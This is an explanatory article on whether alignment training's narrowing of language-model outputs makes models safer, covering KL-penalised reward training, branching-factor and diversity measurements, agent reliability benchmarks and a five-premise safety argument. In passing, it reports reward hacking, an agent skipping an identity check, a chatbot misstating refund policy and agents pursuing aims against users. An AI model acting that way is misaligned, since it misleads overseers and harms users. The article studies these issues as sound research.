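# Does a narrower range of outputs make an AI model safer? Predictability after alignment training and its limits

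## How alignment training narrows what a model says

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After its first phase of training, a model will continue the same prompt in many different ways. Alignment training is the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns this model into an assistant. After alignment training, the model tends to give much the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Some writers consider this consistency a safety benefit, because repeatable behaviour is easier to specify, audit, reproduce and trust. Others reply that a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, and that steady behaviour on familiar prompts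 guarantees little about unfamiliar ones. Both positions depend on how alignment training changes the probabilities.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes the probability of each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore assigns some probability, however small, to every answer it could produce. The full set of these probabilities for one prompt is the model's output distribution. Each run of the prompt draws from the same distribution, so two runs can differ even though the model hasn't changed.

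Users can adjust how the next token is drawn, most commonly with temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Another control, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set threshold, such as 90%. Alignment training changes the probabilities the model computes, while both of these controls adjust them afterwards.

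Before alignment training, a language model is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A good base model's probabilities match the variety of what people write, so an opening line that could belong to a recipe or a complaint should sometimes lead to each. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes three common stages that follow. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example instructions paired with answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on ranked answers. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that earn a reward, which in mathematics or programming can come from an automatic check of correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and still common method, people compare answers, a second model learns from their comparisons to score new ones, and training makes the language model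 more likely to produce answers that score highly. DPO optimises the same objective without the separate scoring model.

### The arithmetic of reward training

Training on reward alone has an obvious end point. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that a model which simply maximises its reward collapses onto whatever scores highest. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The distribution that maximises average reward minus this penalty has an exact form:

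p∗(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is one possible answer, and r(x,y) is the reward that answer earns. The starting model gives the answer probability p_ref(y|x), and p∗(y|x) is its probability at the optimum. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes departure from the starting model, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get the probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every answer and divides each result by the total.

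*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation, which is short. Differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and setting the result to zero gives log p∗ = log p_ref + r/β + a constant. Taking exponentials then yields the formula. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and it is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results already known in control theory.

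A small case shows how strongly the formula can narrow a distribution. Take a prompt with three possible answers and set β = 0.25.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 54.60 | 27.30 | 0.919 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.007 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across answers. It is the sum of −p·log p over all the answers, and it is zero when one answer is certain. Its exponential is the effective number of answers, which is 3 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over three answers. In the example, the effective number falls from 2.80 to 1.36. The chance that two independent runs give the same answer, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 38% to 85%.

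The size of the effect depends heavily on β: answer A's probability would reach only 0.66 with β = 1 but would pass 0.99 with β = 0.1. The effect also differs from that of a lower temperature, which concentrates probability on the answers the model already ranked highest, because reward can change the ranking. If C received the reward of 1 and A received 0, C's probability would rise from 0.2 to about 0.80.

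The exponential also magnifies small differences. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by just 0.1. At β = 0.05 the better-scoring one ends up with 88% of the probability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, who call narrowing the intended effect of such training, point out that a gap like this can arise from a slight majority among the people whose judgments supplied the training signal. (They write the same formula with β inverted, so a larger β in their notation means a weaker penalty.)

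Collapse onto a single answer is not inevitable, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, then even as β shrinks toward zero, the ideal result is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its variety of right answers intact. In practice, training can fall short of this ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this happens because a real network may be unable to represent the filtered distribution exactly. Training with a small β then drifts toward distributions that the network can represent and that earn nearly full reward, and these tend to put almost all their probability on a few right answers. The argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so the extent of narrowing in actual models has to be measured.

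### The branching factor

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the effective number of answers in the example has no direct counterpart for a page of text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, worked per token instead. They treated generation as a walk down a branching tree, in which each token picks a branch. If H is the entropy of the model's whole output for a prompt and N is the output's length in tokens, the branching factor is

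B = exp(H/N)

The branching factor, B, is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A regular tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B to the power N end points, and B is chosen so that this number equals the effective number of outputs. Because the choices multiply, even a modest branching factor can produce a very large number of continuations. Ten steps with a branching factor of 12 lead to about 62 billion effective continuations, while ten steps at 1.2 lead to about six.

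Yang and his co-authors compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, Meta's openly released model families, in sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. They estimated each branching factor from 50 outputs, using temperature 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories, text generation under a list of banned words, and continuations of random character strings. The aligned models' branching factor was typically 2 to 5 times lower than that of their base models. At the first positions of the output, it could be ten times lower, falling from about 12 to about 1.2. Alignment training accounted for most of the difference when the team compared its effect with those of model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt.

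The branching factor also tends to fall as an output grows longer, a trend Yang and colleagues separate from the effect of alignment. It also appears in base models, even on random strings, because a model's predictions become more certain as it conditions on more of its own text. Alignment lowers the branching factor from the start and steepens its early decline, though unexpected material in the context can temporarily raise it.

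If few plausible branches remain after alignment training, loosening sampling controls such as temperature should change little. On science and engineering exam questions, the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% correct when sampling went from cautious to unrestricted, while its aligned counterpart fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller aligned model, with 8 billion parameters, was less stable. It lost about a fifth of its score, compared with nearly a third for its base version.

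The branching factor is an imperfect measure. Its absolute values are lower bounds, since 50 samples miss rare continuations. They also depend on how a model family splits text into tokens, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing models within a family. The gap between base and aligned models also varies with the setting. On those same exam questions at temperature 0.6, base and aligned Llama-3-70B scored 1.31 and 1.28, far less than a factor of two apart, although over 200 tokens that difference compounds to roughly a hundredfold. Finally, because the branching factor counts tokens rather than meanings, two phrasings of the same thought count as two branches.

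Yang and colleagues also tested where the narrowness comes from. The base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each output, but wherever its top choice had a low probability, the much smaller aligned Llama-3-8B supplied a single word. Most of these insertions fell near the start, and the base model's branching factor then dropped toward the level of an aligned model. A short assistant-style opening, such as one beginning with "Sure", was enough to make the rest of the output more predictable. Yang and colleagues infer that alignment training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contained. The experiment shows that such paths exist, but it only indirectly supports the reasonable guess that training works by finding them.

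### From "mode collapse" to self-prediction

Users noticed the narrowing years before anyone measured it this way. In November 2022 a researcher writing as janus described it in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. "Mode collapse" is a term from research on image generators, where it describes a system that keeps producing the same few pictures. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same non-committal reply every time, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single token. Asked for a random number up to 100, it picked 97 unusually often. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became more varied, so a simple change of temperature could not explain the narrowing.

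The post originally blamed RLHF, but Janus soon added a correction that OpenAI had apparently not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, which turned out to have been fine-tuned on highly rated examples. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then tried the prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the fixation on 97 disappeared. The proposed explanation was the KL penalty, which keeps a reward-trained model close to its starting point and is usually absent from ordinary fine-tuning.

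The reply was based on a handful of prompts, and readers disputed it. One found the RLHF model's poems far more uniform than those of text-davinci-002. He also raised a measurement problem that persists. A model may have many options at each word and still end every story with a wedding party, and entropy measured at a single token would not detect this.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, studied longer stretches of text. They sampled 100 continuations for each of 80 short prompts, adjusting the sampling settings so that base and RLHF models used a similar overall variety of phrases. The RLHF outputs still shared long passages. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the outputs. These shared "anchor spans" occurred in the same order across outputs, with the variation between them.

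In the same paper, Li and colleagues suggest why narrowing might be useful to the model. In a long, coherent answer, later sentences must fit earlier ones, which is easier if the model can predict its own continuation. When RLHF models continued their own text, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. They predicted human-written text less well than the base models did, even when it came from the kind of chat data used for alignment. Li and colleagues suspect a basic trade-off between acting and predicting. Their measurements fit that idea, but would also fit a model that became easy to predict merely as a by-product of training.

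### Which stage narrows most

The 2023 dispute was hard to settle because OpenAI did not publish the intermediate versions of its models, and most developers still do not publish theirs. Researchers have since turned to open model families such as OLMo and Tülu, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. In these models, supervised fine-tuning often narrows the outputs more than any other stage.

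In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a digit or rolling a die, each with 100 different lead-in phrases. In the base models, the favoured outcomes changed with the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the phrases produced the same lopsided distribution, which the base model could already produce under some particular wording. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly made the outcomes favoured by that distribution even more likely. The pattern was weaker for numbers between 1 and 500, where there are many possible outcomes.

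Fortier and colleagues found the same order on 100 open-ended questions. After supervised fine-tuning, answers to the same question already read as paraphrases of one another, and later stages added only a little more similarity. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 that showed the format of a metaphor but didn't cover the topics under study. The model then repeatedly wrote that time is a river, though no training example had paired the two. It kept doing so after the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, but five to seven repetitions of that example did teach it the sandwich metaphor. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it therefore holds for light exposure and weakens with repetition.

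Supervised fine-tuning does not account for most of the lost variety in every case, however. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 7B lost further variety at each of the three stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They followed several lines of Olmo 3 models from one base model through 15 tasks and measured how far apart in meaning 16 answers to the same prompt were. The table sets their averages beside Yang and colleagues' stage-by-stage figures for OLMo-2 on story writing.

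| Models | What the study measured | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B (Karouzos and colleagues) | spread of meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B (Karouzos and colleagues) | spread of meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| OLMo-2, 7B (Yang and colleagues) | branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | not reported |
| OLMo-2, 13B (Yang and colleagues) | branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | not reported |

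The two Olmo 3 lines went through the same sequence of methods on different data. Developers fine-tuned the Think model, which reasons at length before answering, on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, and the Instruct model on a broader mix. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in its data, so similar answers should produce a narrow model, and Karouzos and colleagues explain the contrast this way. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model and had to restore variety that was already lost. Both lines ended with similar shares of the base model's spread, 38% and 34%.

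A third model line skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, keeping 93% of its spread. This fits poorly with the idea that reward training causes most of the narrowing. The Think model's final stage fits even less well with the warning that reward training collapses without a KL penalty, since it used no such penalty and slightly widened the model's answers. One likely explanation is that the warning describes the end point of optimisation, and real training stops well before it. The starting state also matters, since Think had little spread left to lose, whereas Instruct lost 37% of the base model's spread in the same stage on a set of school mathematics problems.

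Some of the lost variety was incorrect answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, using tasks with checkable results. On a test of following formatting instructions, about 83% of the loss remained, so the model's range of correct answers had narrowed too. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there was incorrect answers.

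## What "predictable" can mean, and the safety argument step by step

Narrowing a model's outputs makes it predictable in the sense that the same prompt is more likely to produce the same answer if run again. People who call a model predictable often mean more than this, such as that a reworded request will get the same result or that they could have guessed the result beforehand. Many also assume that regular behaviour must be right and harmless. A model can have one of these properties without having the next.

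### Five properties that can come apart

Repeatability is how often the same prompt gets the same answer when run again. Invariance is how far the answer stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as its wording. Foreseeability is how well a person can predict what the model will do. Correctness and safety concern the content of the behaviour. Correctness is whether the answer is right, and safety is whether the model avoids causing serious harm while producing it.

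The differences are easiest to see in agents, which are models that act over many steps and call tools as well as write replies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine a booking agent that finds the right flight when a customer asks to leave on "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when another writes "Friday AM". If the agent handles each message the same way every time, it is perfectly repeatable but not invariant to wording.

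An invariant agent's behaviour can be hard to foresee. An airline's refund agent might decide each case the same way however the customer words it, but base its decision on dozens of details in the customer's record, using a rule that nobody has worked out. Staff would have to run the agent to find out how it would decide a new case. Foreseeable behaviour can also be wrong. If staff know that the agent ignores time zones, they can predict which arrival dates it will get wrong.

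An agent can also reach a correct result unsafely. In another of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an agent makes the booking change a caller wants but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut.

Repeatability depends on what counts as the same answer. If two replies grant the same refund in different words, a measure based on tokens, such as the branching factor, treats them as different, but a test that checks only the airline's database treats them as identical. A repeatability figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison produced it.

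### How the Princeton study measured them

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew their list of properties from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide "reliability" into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and report accuracy separately. Their terms overlap with the five properties but don't match them exactly.

| Property | Their term | What they measured | What the measure misses |
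|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Consistency | Whether five runs of a task all succeed or all fail, and how similar their actions and costs are | Differences between two wrong answers |
| Invariance | Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, reformatting or tool faults, as a share of normal accuracy | Which tasks went from right to wrong |
| Foreseeability | Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success | A person's ability to predict the behaviour in advance |
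| Correctness | Accuracy | Share of tasks completed | Unsafe steps on the way to a right result |
| Safety | Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how badly | Misaligned goals and deliberate attacks |

The preprint covered 14 models, according to the team's newsletter post *New Paper*. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested each model on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the team used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

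The protocol called for five runs of every task. Where the developer allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that change with server load. Reasoning models have no temperature setting, so the team left them on their defaults.

For further runs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The team also renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, so a user could treat a low rating as a warning about the finished result but could not use it to predict the result beforehand. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

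The study's measure closest to repeatability is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t, and Σ adds up the scores of all the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. If one run differs from the other four, the score is 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. The preprint used a faulty version of the formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its outcome-consistency figures are not comparable with the current ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its scores, explains the correction.

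Because the formula counts only success and failure, an agent that fails a task in five different ways gets the maximum consistency score on that task. This helps explain why the least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker, which completed 16.7% of its tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten more accurate agents. Very high accuracy also raises the score, since an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be trivially consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

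The robustness scores have a similar gap. They compare total accuracy before and after a change, with the ratio capped at 1. An agent that solved ten tasks in their original wording and ten different tasks after rewording would score 1, even though its results changed on twenty tasks.

### Where the scores diverge

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show that the scores changed unevenly between the two models.

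| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, while outcome consistency barely increased. With only 26 tasks, one task going from a near-even split to a unanimous result could account for the whole gain in consistency. The drop in compliance, the share of tasks without a rule violation, is too small to mean much on so few tasks.

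Calibration measures how well an agent's confidence matches its success, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy. Their plots show that every agent was overconfident on τ-bench. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence, calculated from their scores, would be about 88% for the older model and 90% for the newer one. Stated confidence would then have hardly changed while the success rate rose toward it.

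Good calibration also doesn't show which tasks will fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings give a user no reason to check one result rather than another. A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

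Consistency was also lower on GAIA. GPT-5.5's overall consistency score, which averages outcomes, actions and costs, was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page. τ-bench's airline setting limits what an agent can do, whereas GAIA's open web research offers many routes to an answer. On both benchmarks, agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, despite higher accuracy.

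Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Averaged over the two benchmarks, Google's lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.73 for outcome consistency and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.69, although Pro completed more tasks (about 62%, compared with about 53%). Among newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.85 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The smaller models' advantage is small and depends on the measure. When the score also includes actions and costs, Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead on both benchmarks, as Princeton's *Provider: Google* page shows.

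Most agents coped well with tool faults and reformatted data but varied widely in how well they handled rewording. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 97% of its accuracy under tool faults and 99% under reformatting, but only 80% when the instructions were reworded. The drops were larger on GAIA. According to Rabanser and colleagues, this is because an airline request still leads to one of a few valid actions even if the agent reads it slightly differently, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can start an entirely different search.

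The contrast with tool faults may be partly due to how mild the fault test was. In the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so an agent would face a lasting failure in roughly 2% of its tool calls. The results on rewording are stronger evidence, because every paraphrase reached the agent.

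Princeton's team changed one condition at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead treats reliability as a surface, R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of repeated runs, ε is the strength of the changes to the input, and λ is the intensity of the tool faults. This notation can represent combinations of conditions, such as when an agent handles rewording well until a tool also fails. The benchmark judges runs on a changed task by the final state of the system, so two runs can count as equivalent even if their text differs.

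### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

Rabanser and colleagues' case for consistency relies on a comparison between equally accurate models. Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every run, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the division takes one line of algebra. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let p be the model's chance of getting a particular question right. Its average score on that question is p, which falls short of the ideal score by 1 − p. That shortfall is the bias. The variance is p(1 − p), and together they give the chance of a wrong answer:

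1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

error = bias² + variance

Model A always fails the same 10% of questions and always gets the rest right. Model B has a 10% chance of failing each question, independently on each run.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on a single run | 10% | 10% |
| Bias², averaged over questions | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance, averaged over questions | 0 | 0.09 |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1 | 0.64 |
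| Error after a majority vote of five runs | 10% | 0.9% |

Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it depends only on the variance and ranks Model A first. A majority vote over five runs reverses the ranking. Model B's vote is wrong only if at least three of the five runs fail, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.0086. Model A gives the same result in all five runs, so voting doesn't change its result.

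The safer choice depends on whether anyone knows where Model A fails. Suppose all its failures involve trips with more than one airline, and staff know this. They can send those requests to a person and let the model handle the other 90% without error. They can't do this with Model B, since any request might be the one that fails. Rabanser and colleagues use this reasoning to prefer the consistent model, whose failures fall on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks". The argument depends mostly on the failures being identifiable. Staff need a description that picks out the failures among requests they have never tested, not just a list of failed test questions.

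If nobody has found the pattern, Model B is easier to use safely. A developer can run each question twice and send any disagreement to a person. Model B's two runs disagree on 18% of questions. Of the 82% where they agree, about 1.2% of the answers are wrong, even if two wrong answers to the same question always match. Model A's runs agree whether the answer is right or wrong, so this check catches none of its errors, and 10% of the agreed answers are wrong.

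It is rarely possible to tell from a single incident which kind of failure caused it. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. We can't tell from one conversation whether the chatbot gave everyone the same false information or only this customer. Repeated runs might have exposed an occasional mistake, but someone would have had to compare the answer with the policy to find a constant one.

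Voting also works only if the results can be compared before any of them takes effect, so it can help with a draft reply but not with a payment the agent has already sent. With a single attempt per request, Model B has a 96% chance of failing a given type of request at least once in 30 uses, whereas Model A never fails on nine types out of ten. That is an advantage for A in unattended work where every failure is harmful. But A's fixed failures are easier to exploit, because an attacker who finds one can trigger it at will.

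Real models make both kinds of error. Extra training that made Model B's answers more uniform could make it resemble Model A without changing its accuracy. Whether that was an improvement would depend on what the developer learned about the remaining failures.

### The safety argument in five premises

The case for counting narrowed outputs as a safety benefit runs as follows:

1. Alignment training narrows a model's outputs.
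2. Narrow outputs repeat.
3. Repeating behaviour is easier to specify, audit, reproduce and trust.
4. What developers saw in tests holds in use.
5. The behaviour that repeats is acceptable.

Therefore, narrowing makes the model safer to use.

Support for these premises is uneven. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the branching factor and Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of meaning both support premise 1. The one clear exception so far is the model that skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all of its spread.

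For a single answer, Premise 2 follows from basic probability, provided that the narrowing applies to the feature being compared. It is less certain for agents. The Princeton study tested commercial assistants that had all undergone alignment training, and their outcomes still differed between runs even with random sampling turned off where possible. The study included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the assistants' consistency came from narrowing.

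Rabanser and colleagues argue directly for parts of premise 3. They point out that an agent's compliance with rules is harder to audit when its sequence of actions changes, and that customers lose trust if identical refund requests get different decisions. Aviation rules, which they take as a model, require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. But they limit the claim to suitable tasks, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency and be of little use.

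They do not assert premise 4. They describe their two benchmarks as a narrow slice of agents' work and recommend repeating tests regularly, because databases, tools and users change after testing. But their practical advice still depends on some version of the premise. They suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, and such a threshold protects customers only to the extent that the agent behaves in deployment as it did in the tests.

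Premise 5 needs evidence about what a model has learned. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) credit RLHF with reducing harmful outputs and improving how models follow instructions, but they list reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as an unsolved problem. One reason they give for the KL penalty is that without it a model may start producing gibberish that happens to score well. A model that produced the same high-scoring gibberish every time would fully satisfy premises 1 and 2, and an auditor could easily reproduce its behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims that conflict with what its user wants.

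Premise 4 does not follow from the first three because an output distribution belongs to one prompt. However narrow that distribution is, it does not limit the distribution for another prompt, which may be just as narrow but concentrated on a different answer. For example, the booking agent handles "Friday morning" correctly every time and "Friday AM" incorrectly every time. Inferring the outputs for one prompt from those for another requires evidence about how the model generalises, which repeated runs of a single prompt do not provide.

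Premise 5 does not follow, for a different reason. Training narrows the outputs in the same way whichever answer the reward favours. In the earlier example with three answers, swapping the rewards of A and C made C the dominant answer. Two independent runs would then agree about two-thirds of the time, up from 38% before training. If C is the harmful answer, training has made the harm more repeatable. Premises 1 to 3 hold in both versions of the example, so a developer cannot use them to determine which version describes the model.

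A more modest argument does not need premises 4 and 5. If a model's answers to a prompt vary little, a developer needs fewer runs to learn what it usually does with that prompt and can use the remaining runs to test more prompts. Narrowing therefore makes some of the evidence for premises 4 and 5 easier to collect. The developer still has to choose the right prompts and judge whether the answers are acceptable.

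## Specifying what the model should do

When janus reported in 2022 that a tuned model gave nearly the same reply on every run, one reader answered that this was often the intended behaviour. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's probability for it is 80%. The model should say "probably" on every run, rather than "yes" on 80% of runs and "no" on the other 20%.

A model that is 80% confident in a claim can state that confidence every time, or it can answer "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the other 20%. Both policies convey the same confidence over many runs, but most users ask only once. Under the second policy, they get a flat "yes" or "no" with no sign of doubt, and the answer is wrong more often than necessary. If 80% of such claims are true, a model that always says "yes" is right 80% of the time, while one that mixes its answers at random is right only 0.8 × 0.8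 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

The first claimed benefit of narrowing a model's outputs is that a developer can compare consistent behaviour with a written rule. Suppose the rule is "express doubt when you are unsure" and the model is unsure about a question. If it always answers "probably", one reply is enough to show that it follows the rule on that question. If it sometimes answers a flat "yes" and sometimes a flat "no", every reply breaks the rule, even if the proportions of "yes" and "no" exactly match the model's confidence.

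The same reader doubted that models of the time could do this and expected them to say "yes" on every run. That behaviour is just as settled, but it breaks the rule and loses some information about the model's confidence. A user could estimate the 80% by asking the mixed model many times, but the model that always says "yes" would give the same answer for a claim it considered 99% likely.

A model whose replies vary can still meet a rule if the rule sets a rate. For example, a developer can require that at least 99% of replies about a certain drug carry a warning. No single reply can then show whether the model complies. Rates also suit some rules badly, since few developers would want to publish an acceptable frequency for recommending a lethal dose.

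### Which tasks call for uniform answers

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) places model outputs on a scale from uniform to varied and argues that the value of variation depends on the purpose of the task. The paper, which reviews earlier research and reports no new experiments, sorts these purposes into four contexts.

| Context | Purpose | Preferred outputs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
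| Epistemic | Correct facts and sound reasoning | Uniform | Invented facts |
| Safety | Keeping to set limits however the user asks | Uniform | A harmful reply to a reworded request |
| Interactional | Usefulness, engagement and new ideas | Varied | The same few ideas every time |
| Societal | Fair representation of people and cultures | Varied | Stereotypes, or groups that never appear |

One question can involve several contexts at once. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" For safety, the model should filter out dangerous doses every time. For accuracy, it should keep to verified facts about medicines and their interactions. To be useful, it should offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. The reply should therefore be uniform about doses and facts but varied in the treatments it offers.

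A model could meet all three demands in this example by giving the same well-chosen list of treatments to everyone who asked, and a developer could check that list against medical guidance. Dhingra distinguishes variety within one answer, as in this list, from variety across repeated answers, and reports that current models tend toward the first. Giving the same list every time would be a failure in a brainstorming tool, where a user who asks again wants something new.

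In the safety context, uniformity requires invariance as well as repeatability. Dhingra's standard is that a model should keep refusing a prohibited request when the user paraphrases it, translates it or presents it as role-play. According to Dhingra, businesses also consider it a compliance failure when a commercial chatbot answers the same question inconsistently, and several legal frameworks require traceable decisions in high-stakes uses.

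The contexts sometimes conflict in ways that a longer answer cannot fix. Dhingra cites research in which reward models trained for safety gave lower scores to African American English, so training for uniform safe behaviour can also suppress a dialect. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid a stereotype but make the diagnosis worse. The framework helps a developer find such conflicts, but Dhingra acknowledges that it doesn't resolve them, so whoever writes the specification still has to choose.

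### Decisions and wording

A specification for the chronic-pain question needs to distinguish what the model decides from how it carries out the decision. The decision might be to refuse, warn or comply. A model that decides to warn can still choose among many wordings, examples and treatment options. Most safety rules concern the decision, while most complaints about repetitive models are about the wording or the ideas.

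The entropy of a model's replies divides exactly along this line, as long as each reply expresses one decision:

H(reply) = H(decision) + H(reply | decision)

The last term is the average entropy that remains once the decision is known. Suppose one model refuses a dangerous request on 90% of runs and complies on 10%, with a single fixed text for each. Its effective number of replies is about 1.4. Another model always refuses but picks evenly among 20 polite refusals, so its effective number is 20. The first model has much lower total entropy, even though it sometimes gives dangerous help and the second never does.

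If alignment training could narrow a model's decisions only by narrowing everything else too, developers would have to accept dull models to get safe ones. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested whether this trade-off is necessary in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. Their method, REDIPO, starts from an aligned model and its base model and uses a further round of DPO to restore some of the base model's variety.

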